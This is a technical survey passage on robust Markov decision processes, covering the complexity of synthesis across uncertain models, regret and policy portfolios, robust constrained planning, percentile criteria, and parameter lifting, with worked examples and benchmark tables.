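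Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard by building one model for each clause of a logical formula. The agent goes through the variables in order and sets each to true or false. In each clause's model, it reaches the goal as soon as some variable makes that clause true, and it fails if none does. If the agent sets every variable itself, it can succeed with certainty in all models exactly when the formula is satisfiable, which already makes the problem NP-hard.

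The problem becomes harder when chance sets some of the variables. For example, if the clauses are "x or y" and "not x or not y", and a coin toss sets x before the agent chooses y, the agent must give y the opposite value. It has to remember x, because the state in which it chooses y doesn't record the toss. When coin tosses and choices alternate many times, the agent needs a good reply to every sequence of tosses, and deciding whether it has one is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. These runs have a fixed length, so the hardness also applies to the first question in the table.

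A winning policy may need exponentially many memory states. In another construction by van der Vegt and colleagues, a run passes through n stages, and each stage rules out one of two models. Of the 2n models, n remain at the end. The agent then has only n guesses at the true model, so it must remember exactly which ones remain. There are 2ⁿ possibilities, over a billion for 60 models. A program can store the outcomes in n bits, but a table with an entry for every memory state would be exponentially large.

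The same kind of recursion handles richer requirements. Chatterjee and colleagues show that, for a list of candidate models, deciding whether an agent can stay within a set of safe states with certainty is PSPACE-complete. Suilen (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, proves the same complexity result for Rabin objectives, which specify what must or must not happen infinitely often. For POMDPs, deciding whether an agent can satisfy a Rabin objective is undecidable even when the required probability is 1.

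If a guaranteed probability arbitrarily close to 1 is enough, the agent can also rely on statistical evidence, as with the lamp. Or it can try an action that would eventually succeed in one model and, if nothing happens for a long time, conclude that another model is probably true. With many models, the algorithm also has to find a safe order to discard them. Chatterjee and colleagues solve this problem in polynomial space, and in polynomial time when the number of models is fixed.

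### The best guaranteed probability

Raskin and Sankur prove that synthesis is NP-hard for thresholds below 1, even with only two models and no loops. In a version of their construction, an agent passes through several stages, each labelled with a whole number v. At each stage it bets on model 1 or model 2. If the bet is right, it escapes with probability 1 − 1/v. If it doesn't escape, it moves on to the next stage, and it fails if it hasn't escaped by the end of the last one.

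Suppose the stages have the numbers 2, 3 and 6. The agent can bet on model 1 at the first two stages and on model 2 at the third. It then fails with probability ½ × ⅓ = 1/6 in model 1 and 1/6 in model 2, so it escapes with probability at least 5/6.

Suppose there are two stages with the numbers 4 and 9. The product is again 36, but no plan fails with probability 1/6 in both models. The best deterministic plan bets on a different model at each stage and fails with probability 1/4 in one model and 1/9 in the other. If the agent tosses a coin to decide which model to bet on first, it fails with probability 13/72 in both, which is slightly more than 1/6.

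If V is the product of all the numbers, the two failure probabilities of any deterministic plan multiply to 1/V, so their sum is smallest when both equal 1/√V. Averaging over several plans therefore can't bring both probabilities down to 1/√V unless one of the plans already does. The agent can guarantee success with probability 1 − 1/√V exactly when the numbers divide into two groups with equal products, and deciding whether they do is NP-hard.

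Raskin and Sankur extend this to approximate answers, but they allow errors of up to 1/(4√V), which is too large for the argument to work. For 4 and 9, the limit is 1/24, but the coin toss misses the target by only 1/72. The argument works for errors below 1/(2V²). Since V can be exponential in the input length, the proof doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for two models and a fixed error such as 0.01.

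With many models, the problem stays hard even if we allow a small fixed error. In the construction with one model per clause, any policy amounts to a random choice of assignment. If every assignment violates at least a fraction δ of the clauses, the policy therefore fails with probability at least δ in at least one model. By the PCP theorem, there is a fixed δ > 0 for which it is NP-hard to distinguish such formulas from satisfiable ones. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish a best guarantee of 1 from one of at most 1 − δ, whether or not the agent has memory.

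The known algorithms are far slower than these lower bounds require. Raskin and Sankur show that, with two models, after exponentially many steps the agent has very probably either finished or seen enough to identify the true model. It can then forget its history and follow the best policy for that model. But the number of possible histories of this length is doubly exponential (2 to the power of an exponential), and so is the space their algorithm needs. Chatterjee and colleagues obtain a doubly exponential bound for any number of models. If the agent has only K memory states, the two-model problem reduces to a system of quadratic equations, solvable in space polynomial in K and the size of the model.

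### Memoryless policies and the reach of exact solvers

People who have to carry out a policy often want one without memory, but this restriction doesn't make synthesis easy. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton proved that it is NP-hard to find the deterministic policy with the best weighted average value across the models, among policies that depend only on the current state and the time step. For the worst case, van der Vegt and colleagues show that it is NP-complete to decide whether some memoryless policy reaches the goal with certainty in every model.

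Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, tested how well exact methods work in practice. Their best method, a branch-and-bound search, first computes a separate optimal policy for each model, which is easy. The average value of these policies is an upper bound on what a common policy can achieve. The search then fixes the action for one state and time step after another, using the same action in every model, and abandons a branch when its upper bound falls below the value of the best common policy found so far.

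The test problems were about machine maintenance, with 5 to 20 models and a 300-second time limit. The search solved 409 of 480 instances to within 1 per cent of the optimum, while the two methods based on integer programming solved only 50. The table shows averages for 20 clearly different models.

| States | Actions | Time steps | Possible policies | Time | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
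| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 1 s | under 1% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 48 s | under 1% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 219 s | 3.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 281 s | 10.9% |

When the 20 models were very similar, the search took less than 0.1 seconds at every size. A policy optimal for the average of the models was already close to the best, so the search only had to confirm this.

These models are tiny compared with the interval models that robust value iteration handles, some of which have more than a million states. The experiments also optimised the weighted average, though Steimle and colleagues explain that the search is easy to adapt to the worst case. A search that runs out of time can still provide a safety guarantee. The best policy found so far may not be optimal, but evaluating it in every model gives its exact worst-case value.

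### When nature can also observe

A robust POMDP combines partial observation with uncertain probabilities, such as an interval for each transition probability. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robust POMDP's value depends on details that don't matter in many fully observed problems.

One of these is the order of moves, which already mattered for the two side-by-side gates and can matter even without partial observation. In an example with a single uncertain probability, the agent can guarantee 150 if nature must choose before seeing the agent's action, but only 30 if nature sees the action first.

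Partial observation also creates a gap between static and dynamic nature for (s,a)-rectangular sets, which have no such gap under full observation. An agent that can't see the state generally needs to remember its observations. Dynamic nature can also use past observations to adapt its choices to what the agent is likely to do next. In an (s,a)-rectangular example by Bovy and colleagues, the best guarantee is 66⅔ against static nature and 65½ against dynamic nature.

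Bovy and colleagues explain that, for a delivery drone, static nature suits the fixed drift from a dented blade and dynamic nature suits changing wind. Some cases fall in between, such as when a city tries several positions for the monitors in its no-fly zones before settling on one.

Existing algorithms for robust POMDPs make different assumptions about these points, often without stating them. If a solver assumes that nature is static but the drone flies in changing wind, the solver's guarantee may be too high.

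## Requirements that are hard even when the uncertainty is independent

When the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and the requirement concerns one expected total, nature never has to do less damage in one state to do more in another. But a requirement that compares two policies, sets several limits at once or tolerates failure in a few models can link nature's choices across states, even when the uncertainty set doesn't.

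### Regret

Suppose a drone may have to fly in a storm, when nothing works well. Policy A delivers its parcel with probability 0.1 in the storm and 0.5 in calm weather. Policy B delivers it with probability 0.09 in the storm and 0.99 in calm weather. The robust value favours A, because it considers only the storm. Regret instead measures how much a policy loses against the best policy for the true model:

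regret of π = max over P in U of [V*(P) − V(π, P)]

Here V*(P) is the best value any policy achieves under P. If A and B are the only options, A has a regret of 0.49 and B has 0.01.

Both terms use the same P, so regret is high only if there is a single model in which π does badly and some other policy does well. Suppose a robot can take a detour, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or drive to a junction. At the junction, the left road succeeds with probability 0.5 and the right road with an unknown probability p between 0 and 1. If the robot always drives to the junction and turns right, its regret is 0.6, reached at p = 0, where it should have taken the detour. Maximizing the first term and minimizing the second separately gives 1 − 0 = 1, because the best policy is evaluated at p = 1 and the robot's policy at p = 0. This method always gives an upper bound on regret, and it takes polynomial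 time for independent polytopes, but the bound can be far above the true regret.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, derive a Bellman equation for regret and present their algorithm as exact for independent uncertainty. The algorithm sums the loss at each step and lets nature pick a new model each time. In the junction example, this overstates the regret. If the robot turns left, nature can set p = 0 at the start, where skipping the detour costs 0.1, and p = 1 at the junction, where turning left costs 0.5. The algorithm gives a total of 0.6, but the true regret is 0.5. The error arises because the best policy's value at the start depends on a row that nature picks at another state. The result is still a sound upper bound, as is any worst case against dynamic nature.

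### Two policies that read the same switches

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves that certifying a policy's regret is coNP-hard for (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty sets, even when the model has no loops. The reduction starts from a 3-SAT formula. Each occurrence of a variable in a clause gets two switches, labelled "true" and "false", and nature turns each switch on or off independently.

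Two policies read these switches. The clause policy goes through the clauses and succeeds if it finds a true literal in each one. It accepts a literal only if the switch for the value that makes it true is on and the other switch is off. The consistency policy picks a variable at random, reads another switch that gives the variable's overall value, and succeeds if the switch for that value is on at every occurrence. Each occurrence needs two switches because a memoryless policy can't store which value it is checking.

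The clause policy receives a reward of 1 when it succeeds and the consistency policy receives −1, so the difference between their values is the sum of their success probabilities. Nature can easily make either policy succeed, but it can make both succeed with certainty only by setting the switches according to a satisfying assignment. The largest difference is therefore 2 if the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise it is at most 2 − 1/n, because either the clause policy fails or at least one variable fails the consistency check.

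A policy's regret is measured against the best policy, which need not be the clause policy. Engelen and colleagues therefore give each state a bonus action that does what the clause policy would do and gives a large extra reward. Taking the bonus actions is then optimal in every model, so the regret of the consistency policy is a known constant plus the difference above. Certifying that this regret stays below a suitable threshold proves that the formula is unsatisfiable.

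In synthesis, the agent could collect the bonuses itself. To prevent this, the reduction lets nature redirect them to a disastrous state. A policy that relies on the bonuses then has huge regret in some model, but in other models the bonuses are safe and still set the standard against which regret is measured. With this addition, finding a policy with low regret is coNP-hard.

The problem is also NP-hard. The proof changes the roles so that the comparison policy looks for a violated clause, while the agent names an assignment and checks it against the switches. If the formula is unsatisfiable, a randomising agent still names some assignment with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, and nature can exploit that assignment. The gap between the satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases is therefore exponentially small, so this proof doesn't show whether an approximately best policy is hard to find.

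For deterministic policies in models without loops, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary replies with a better policy and a corner of each row's uncertainty set. Corners are enough because a run uses each uncertain row at most once, so the difference in value between two policies is linear in each row.

Loops can move the worst case away from the corners. In an example from Engelen and colleagues with γ = ½, an attempt fails with probability x. One policy tries again after a failure and the other gives up, and the difference between their values is

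x(1 − x) / (4 − x)

This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and its maximum is 7 − 4√3, or about 0.072, at x = 4 − 2√3. Engelen and colleagues combine many such loops to encode the question of whether a sum of square roots is at least a given whole number. A computer can easily approximate such a sum, but the sum may be extremely close to the whole number, and the classical bounds on the number of digits needed to compare them are exponential.

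The table uses two complexity classes related to ∃ℝ. ∀ℝ covers problems of deciding whether polynomial conditions hold for all real values of their variables. ∃∀ℝ covers problems of deciding whether some of the variables can be given real values that make the conditions hold for all real values of the others. A portfolio, explained below, is a set of policies.

| Task | Independent polytopes | Coupled polytopes |
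|---|---|---|
| Certify the regret of one policy | coNP-hard and square-root-sum-hard, in ∀ℝ | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Find one randomised policy | NP-hard, coNP-hard and square-root-sum-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | ∀ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ |
| Certify a portfolio | ∀ℝ-complete | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Find a portfolio of at most k policies | as hard as for one policy, or harder | ∃∀ℝ-complete |

Independence thus helps much less than it does for the robust value, where certification for polytopes is in P.

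### Improving on an existing policy

A company that already runs a policy may only want a guarantee that a new one is no worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, study this comparison for (s,a)-rectangular sets and state that it is NP-hard. Engelen and colleagues point out that the 2016 proof works only with a restriction on the policies, and they give a proof without that restriction.

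In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the existing policy earns 2 in one model and 1 in another. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 in both. Neither alternative improves on the existing policy in both models, but tossing a coin between them earns 2.5 and 1.5, a gain of ½ in each. The usual test would reject the coin toss because it compares the new policy's worst value, 1.5, with the existing policy's best value, 2. It would also reject the existing policy compared with itself, since that policy's worst value is 1 and its best is 2.

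The problem becomes easy if the transition probabilities under the existing policy are known exactly. That policy's value is then a constant, which leaves an ordinary robust planning problem. Petrik and colleagues suggest assuming this in general, since most of the data usually come from running the existing policy. But the guarantee then depends on the assumption, because if the existing policy is better than estimated, the new one may be worse than it.

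### Portfolios of policies

A single policy must compromise between models, so even the best one may have high regret. Engelen and colleagues propose preparing a small portfolio of memoryless policies in advance and selecting among them once evidence about the true model is available. The regret of a portfolio is the loss of its best member in the worst model.

For example, suppose an actuator has nine settings, c = 0, ⅛, ¼, …, 1, and succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)² for an unknown p between 0 and 1. The best single setting, ½, has a regret of ¼. The three settings 0, ½ and 1 together have a regret of 1/16, and adding ¼ and ¾ reduces it to 1/64.

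Certifying a portfolio of policies means showing that at least one of them meets the requirement in every possible model. This is ∀ℝ-complete even for independent uncertainty sets. A counterexample is a single model in which every policy falls short. Each policy's shortfall can be a different polynomial in the same unknown probabilities, so finding a counterexample requires solving a system of polynomial inequalities.

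Engelen and colleagues therefore construct portfolios heuristically. They divide the range of the unknown parameters into 100 cells, compute the best policy for the middle of each cell and estimate how much it loses in every other cell. A clustering algorithm then groups policies with similar losses and keeps one from each group. They tested this on models of drones flying through wind and of data-centre cooling, each with two shared parameters. The largest drone model has 1,813 states, and constructing its portfolios took 39 minutes.

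| Policies in the portfolio | Drone, medium | Drone, large | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.126 | 14.28 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 2.82 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

Adding a second policy removes most of the regret. But each figure is the largest loss among 1,000 randomly drawn models, so the true regret may be higher, and the figures don't guarantee a limit on it. They also apply only if the agent already uses the best policy in the set. After 10,000 trials in the data-centre test, a standard trial-and-error algorithm had found the best of ten policies in only about half the runs, though its choice was almost as good as the best.

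In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) also find that adding the second policy helps most. They consider a finite list of models and assume that the true one becomes known just before the run, as when a rescue team inspects a disaster area before starting. Preparing a plan for every possible layout would take too much training and approval. The problem is NP-hard even for one policy, since any 3-SAT formula can be translated into a list of models for which some memoryless policy has zero regret exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Their exact search groups the models that share a policy and finds the best policy for each group.

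A remedy that needs less computation keeps the robust value as the main criterion and uses the other models to break ties. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and ½. In the worst case, ξ = 0, neither action reaches that state, so all policies tie on robust value, although the second action is better whenever ξ is positive. The paper's method finds a policy with the best robust value such that no other policy does at least as well in every model and better in at least one. For s-rectangular sets, finding one takes only slightly longer than robust value iteration. The method doesn't bound regret, though. In the storm example, A is the only policy with the best robust value, so there is no tie to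 break.

### A high reward within a safety limit

An agent often has to meet safety requirements while pursuing a separate goal, such as delivering as many parcels as possible while keeping the expected number of collisions below a limit. In a robust constrained MDP, the task is to find the policy with the highest robust reward among those that meet every limit under every model in U. With one known model, this problem can be solved by a linear program.

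The worst-case model for the reward may differ from the worst-case model for the limit. Suppose a machine is either in production or in maintenance. In each hour of production, the policy requests maintenance with probability x, and a crew is free with an unknown probability q between 0.25 and 1. If maintenance is requested and a crew is free, the machine spends the next hour in maintenance. In the long run, it spends xq/(1 + xq) of its time in maintenance and 1/(1 + xq) in production.

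If the machine must spend at least 10 per cent of its time in maintenance, the worst case is q = 0.25, which requires x to be at least 4/9. The worst case for production is q = 1, where x = 4/9 gives a production share of 9/13, or about 0.69. The two guaranteed shares, 0.10 and 0.69, add up to 0.79, although the actual shares add up to 1 in every model.

Memory helps here, even though the uncertainty is independent. A policy that requests maintenance whenever maintenance's share so far is below 10 per cent achieves long-run production of 0.9 for every q. The theorem that memoryless policies are enough for independent sets applies only to a single objective.

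Certification remains easy because it needs only one robust evaluation per limit, each with its own worst model, and this takes polynomial time for independent polytopes. Synthesis is hard because one policy has to do well under several pairs of a cost function and its worst model, much as it must with a list of candidate models. Kitamura and colleagues proved in April 2026 that, for (s,a)-rectangular sets, it is NP-hard to find even an approximately optimal memoryless policy and NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets all the limits. Their proof uses many cost functions, so it doesn't settle the common case of a single safety limit. For interval models and dynamic nature, *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2017) shows that meeting several requirements at once is PSPACE-hard, and gives a value-iteration method for approximating the achievable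 combinations.

### What solvers do about the limit

Most practical methods replace the limit by a penalty. In the machine example, they would maximise

guaranteed production + λ · (guaranteed maintenance share − 0.1)

and adjust the multiplier λ until the limit holds. With one known model, the right λ gives the true optimum. Here it doesn't. For every λ, either x = 0 or x = 1 is best, and at λ = 2.5 they tie with a score of 0.75. This is more than the 0.69 that a memoryless policy can achieve within the limit. The policy x = 0 never requests maintenance and breaks the limit, and x = 1 guarantees production of only 0.5. The example is an undiscounted version of the two-state model with which *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proves that such a gap can occur.

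Even for a fixed λ, the penalised problem can be hard to optimise. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two models. Changing the policy lowers the cost in one model but brings the policy closer to its limit in the other. The two effects cancel, so a gradient method stops at a bad policy.

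They proposed guessing a target y for the cost and minimising the larger of the cost's excess over y and the violation of the limit. Bisection then finds the smallest achievable y. The paper originally claimed that this always finds a near-optimal policy, but an erratum withdraws the claim because the inner minimisation can also get stuck. The search may then wrongly report that no policy meets the limit.

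None of these methods guarantees a safe policy by itself. For independent polytopes, a separate robust evaluation of each limit can determine whether a policy is safe, whatever method produced it. If the policy violates a limit, one can tighten that limit in the optimisation and try again, but this may not work.

### Guarantees for most models

If there is a probability distribution over models, such as one derived from data, the agent may accept failure in a small share of them. The percentile criterion, which Erick Delage and Shie Mannor studied in 2010, asks for a policy π and the largest level y such that

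Pr[ V(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − ε

where P is drawn from the distribution. With ε = 0.05, the policy must achieve y in 95 per cent of models, weighted by their probability. The agent in effect chooses which models to give up, and this choice depends on its behaviour in all states. The criterion therefore links the states even if the distribution treats every row as independent, since bad luck in one state can make up for good luck in another.

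The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that Delage and Mannor proved the problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty about the transition probabilities, and also for general uncertainty about the rewards when the transition probabilities are known. In the second case, let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and suppose there are 100 equally likely reward tables. For each table r, requiring the total Σ x(s, a)r(s, a) to reach y gives a linear inequality in x. A linear program can find an x that satisfies all 100 inequalities, if one exists, but choosing the best 95 to satisfy is a combinatorial problem that is NP-hard in general.

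The problem becomes tractable if the rewards follow a joint normal distribution. The total is then also normal, with mean m·x and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx), where m contains the mean rewards and Σ their covariances. For ε = 0.05, the level that the policy exceeds with probability 0.95 is

m·x − 1.645 √(xᵀΣx)

The standard deviation is a convex function of x, so the whole expression is concave. Maximising it under the linear constraints of ordinary planning is a second-order cone program, which a computer can solve to any precision in polynomial time. The same holds for every ε up to ½. Correlations between the rewards of different states, whatever their form, do not make the problem intractable.

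The problem has no comparable solution when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the value is no longer linear in the unknowns. Delage and Mannor instead maximise an approximate average value over the distribution. The resulting error is of order 1/√(εN), where N is the number of observations for the least observed state and action. This maximisation isn't convex either, and a bound of this order doesn't certify a particular policy.

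*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) develops a sound alternative, which is to build an independent uncertainty set that contains the true model with probability 1 − ε and plan for its worst case. This can be very conservative. In an example from *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a single move leads to one of three outcomes worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Their probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, so the bad outcome is unlikely. An L1 ball chosen to contain 80 per cent of the distribution guarantees a value of only 0.025, although the value exceeds about 0.153 with probability 0.8. The ball has to be large enough to cover uncertainty about how often each of the two good outcomes occurs. This uncertainty is harmless because they are worth the same, but in the worst case the whole radius of the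 ball goes toward making the bad outcome more likely.

The loss can grow further with many rows. If 100 independent rows must all lie in their sets with 95 per cent probability, each set must contain its row with about 99.95 per cent probability.

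## Enclosing coupled uncertainty in an independent set: sound bounds and what they lose

Certification takes polynomial time for independent polytopes and is coNP-hard for coupled ones. A natural workaround is to enclose a coupled set U in an independent set U′ and certify policies against U′.

Suppose a policy π achieves at least m under every model in U′. Every model in U is also in U′, so π achieves at least m under every model in U. In symbols,

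min over P in U of V(π, P) ≥ min over P in U′ of V(π, P)

If the right side reaches τ, the policy is safe at level τ. The argument requires only that U lies inside U′, so it holds for discounted values, reachability probabilities and any kind of policy. It also applies to synthesis, because a policy that guarantees m over U′ guarantees at least m over U. If the right side is below τ, the policy may still be safe, because the worst-case model in U′ may lie outside U.

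The smallest independent set around U contains every combination of rows that each occur somewhere in U, even if they never occur together. Goyal and Grand-Clément give an example with two states that share one unknown distribution w from a set W. U consists of the pairs (w, w), but the smallest independent set contains all pairs (w₁, w₂) with w₁ and w₂ in W. If W is a line segment, U is the diagonal of a square and the enclosure is the whole square.

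In the first gate example, where the gates open with probabilities p and 1 − p and p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the enclosure treats the gates as independent and gives 0.16 instead of the true 0.24. If the requirement is 0.2, this bound is too low to certify the gates. A robust planner using the enclosure takes the detour, because 0.2 is higher than 0.16, so its guarantee falls from 0.24 to 0.2. Evaluating the chosen policy more carefully can't recover the difference, because the detour succeeds with probability 0.2.

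Letting p change at every step also lowers the bound for the gates to 0.16, so assuming such changes only as a precaution loosens the bound by the same 0.08.

### Splitting the range of a parameter

Cutting the range of p into pieces and enclosing each piece separately recovers part of the loss. If p lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the first gate opens with probability at least 0.4 and the second with probability at least 0.5, so the bound is 0.20. The piece from 0.5 to 0.6 gives the same number by symmetry. Since p must lie in one of the two pieces, the gates are safe at level 0.20. With four equal pieces the lowest bound is 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22, and with n equal pieces it is

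0.24 − 0.08/n

Certifying the gates at 0.239 takes 80 pieces of equal width. Only pieces near the ends of the range have to be that narrow, so 18 pieces of suitable widths are enough. The procedure never finishes at exactly 0.24, because the piece that starts at p = 0.4 has a bound below 0.24 however narrow it is.

Software for parametric models automates this through parameter lifting, which *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) introduced. The method gives each state its own copy of every parameter, which removes the coupling. It assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in each parameter when the others are held fixed, so the worst case lies at the ends of the parameters' ranges. Nature then has finitely many choices at each state. A parametric Markov chain becomes an ordinary MDP in which nature picks the actions, and a parametric MDP becomes a two-player game. If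 the result is inconclusive, the program splits the parameter region and repeats the analysis on each part.

*Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) explains that the lowest and highest success probabilities in the new MDP are lower and upper bounds on the true probability throughout the region. If the upper bound is below τ, the policy is unsafe for every parameter value in that region, so one such region is enough to show that the policy fails the worst-case guarantee.

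Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, work through a chain that reaches a bad state with probability p(1 − p)q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. They want to show that this probability stays below 0.2. The true maximum is 0.175, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, but the enclosure gives an upper bound of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294. Splitting the range of p at 0.4 gives a bound of 0.196 for the lower part, which is good enough, and 0.252 for the upper part, which needs further splitting. The proof takes at least six interval models.

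Sometimes one cut removes the entire loss. In another of their examples, an agent moves back and forth between two states until it exits. It can exit from the first with probability p and from the second with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0 and 1. The two probabilities can't both be 0, so the agent is certain to exit eventually. The enclosure allows both to be 0, so its lower bound on the probability of ever exiting is 0. Cutting the range at p = 0.5 raises the bound to 1 on each half, because the second state's exit probability is at least 0.5 on the lower half and the first state's is at least 0.5 on the upper half.

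Splitting is less helpful for synthesis. A planner can find a good policy for each piece, but the agent doesn't know which piece contains the true p, so it needs one policy for all of them. The pieces then act as a list of candidate models, for which synthesis is hard. When there are only a few candidate policies, as with the gates and the detour, one can certify each and keep the best.

### Why the number of pieces explodes

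Suppose there are k pairs of gates, each with its own unknown xᵢ between 0.4 and 0.6, and a random draw decides which pair the agent faces. The robust value is still 0.24 and the enclosure still gives 0.16. Cutting every range into four equal pieces raises the bound to 0.22, but it divides the parameter region into 4ᵏ boxes, which is more than a million for k = 10.

The number of boxes needed grows exponentially with k, however they are chosen. The region has 2ᵏ corners, and the success probability is 0.24 at each of them. If a box contains a corner and spans the whole range of m parameters, its bound is at most 0.24 − 0.08m/k. A bound of at least 0.22 therefore requires m ≤ k/4, so each box contains at most 2^(k/4) corners. Covering all the corners takes at least 2^(3k/4) boxes, which is over a billion for k = 40.

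Certifying this agent that way is unnecessary, because one can find the worst case for each pair separately and average the results. Heck and colleagues exploit such structure by rewriting the model before enclosing it.

Their big-step transformation replaces a stretch of the model in which one parameter occurs several times with direct transitions. For a pair of gates, this leaves one transition with probability p(1 − p), which lies between 0.24 and 0.25 over the range of p. The enclosure of the new model gives 0.24 without splitting. In their example with the bad state, the same transformation gives the exact maximum of 0.175.

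The transformation also changes the order of events. Suppose a commuter first sees whether the wind is favourable, which happens half the time, and then cycles with an unknown probability p or takes the bus. The bus is on time 40 per cent of the time, and the bicycle is on time only with a favourable wind. The chance of being on time is lowest if p = 0 when the wind is favourable and p = 1 when it isn't. The enclosure allows p to differ in this way, so it gives a lower bound of 0.2. If the model instead draws the means of transport before the wind, the chance of being on time for each value of p stays the same, but p occurs only once, so the bound rises to the true minimum of 0.4.

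Repeating this kind of rewriting until no intermediate states remain gives an exact formula, but that formula is a rational function of the parameters and can be exponentially large. Heck and colleagues therefore merge only loop-free stretches that involve a single parameter. They never change the order in which different parameters occur along a path, since that can make the bounds worse. Because certification is coNP-hard, no efficient rewriting can give exact bounds for every coupled model unless P = NP.

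### What current tools can handle

The 2016 paper reports that, for models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions, lifting quickly classified at least 95 per cent of the parameter region as safe or unsafe. The rest includes the border between safe and unsafe values, because no bound can classify a piece of the region that contains both.

Heck and colleagues ran their tests on one processor core with 32 gigabytes of memory and a 60-minute limit. They used gradient search to find bad parameter values, then used the solver to try to prove that no others were worse by more than a small margin, which was 0.00001 in the hardest tests. On a benchmark called nrp, the solver ran out of time with five parameters without the big-step transformation, but with it solved the 100-parameter version in under two seconds, without any splitting. On some regions of other benchmarks,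 the transformation took more time than it saved. The tests include only problems that at least one version of the solver finished in time, so they compare the two versions but don't show how often both fail.

The original method can also fail because of a single state. If a state has n successors whose probabilities depend on n − 1 parameters, nature has 2ⁿ⁻¹ corners to choose from. The original method took 126 seconds for n = 23 and ran out of memory at n = 24. Heck and colleagues replace the list of corners with one interval per transition, as in the interval models discussed earlier, and solve every case up to n = 32 in under a second. On problems that both methods can handle, the interval version takes about 1.5 times as long on average.

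Intervals can also combine unknown probabilities with yes-or-no design choices. One test had 16 such choices and two unknown probabilities. Checking all 65,536 designs one at a time took almost 12 minutes, but splitting the joint region took 0.62 seconds and 128 pieces, because many pieces covered several designs at once.

Lifting has since spread to models in which events happen at random times. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) uses it to bound the chance of reaching a target before a deadline. The bound may be wrong if successive random choices share a parameter, because the worst case can then lie between the endpoints of the parameter's range. The paper then introduces auxiliary parameters, which loosen the bound, but splitting the parameter ranges finely enough can still bring it as close to the true value as desired.

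### Bounds that vary with the parameters

Splitting keeps the enclosure and shrinks the region. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, whose 2013 paper contains the standard hardness theorem, instead relax the problem in a way that keeps part of the coupling. Let ξ be the list of unknown parameters and suppose that the transition probabilities P_ξ are linear in ξ, up to a constant. For a fixed policy, look for a function w that satisfies

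w(s, ξ) ≤ Σ P_ξ(s, s′) [r(s, s′) + γ w(s′, ξ)]

for every state s and every allowed ξ. Replacing w by the right side never lowers it, and repeating this leads to the true value under ξ. So w never exceeds the true value, and its minimum over ξ at the starting state is a sound bound.

The true value satisfies the condition, but it is usually too complicated a function of ξ to search for directly. If w is not allowed to depend on ξ, the best bound comes from the smallest s-rectangular enclosure. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem let w be a linear function of ξ plus a constant, which Li and colleagues call a linear decision rule.

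For the two gates, w at the second gate can be 1 − p, the exact success probability from there. At the first gate, w may then be at most p(1 − p), and the constant 0.24 qualifies because

p(1 − p) − 0.24 = (p − 0.4)(0.6 − p)

and neither factor is negative when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. The bound is therefore 0.24, with no splitting. An enclosure has to use the constant 0.4 at the second gate, which leads back to 0.16.

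The condition on w is generally a quadratic inequality in ξ, because it multiplies P_ξ by w. Deciding whether such an inequality holds over a polytope can be NP-hard. The relaxation accepts an inequality only if the difference between its two sides is a sum of squares plus nonnegative multiples of the functions that define the set, as with the product above. A semidefinite program, which is a conic optimisation problem whose unknowns include matrices, can search for w and the multipliers together. Such programs can be solved to any fixed precision in polynomial time.

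The result is always sound and at least as good as the s-rectangular bound, but it may not be exact. Suppose an agent must pass four gates that open with probabilities p, p, 1 − p and 1 − p, in that order, where p can be as low as 0.4 or as high as 0.6. The true robust value is 0.24² = 0.0576. The enclosure gives 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, and the best linear rule gives about 0.0553.

Li and colleagues point out that linear rules are accurate only for small uncertainty sets. When the value varies smoothly with ξ, a linear function can approximate it with an error proportional to the square of the set's width, while a constant's error is proportional to the width. Halving the width therefore cuts the linear function's error to about a quarter, but the constant's only to a half. No useful accuracy guarantee can hold for all polytopes, because achieving even a small fixed error is NP-hard.

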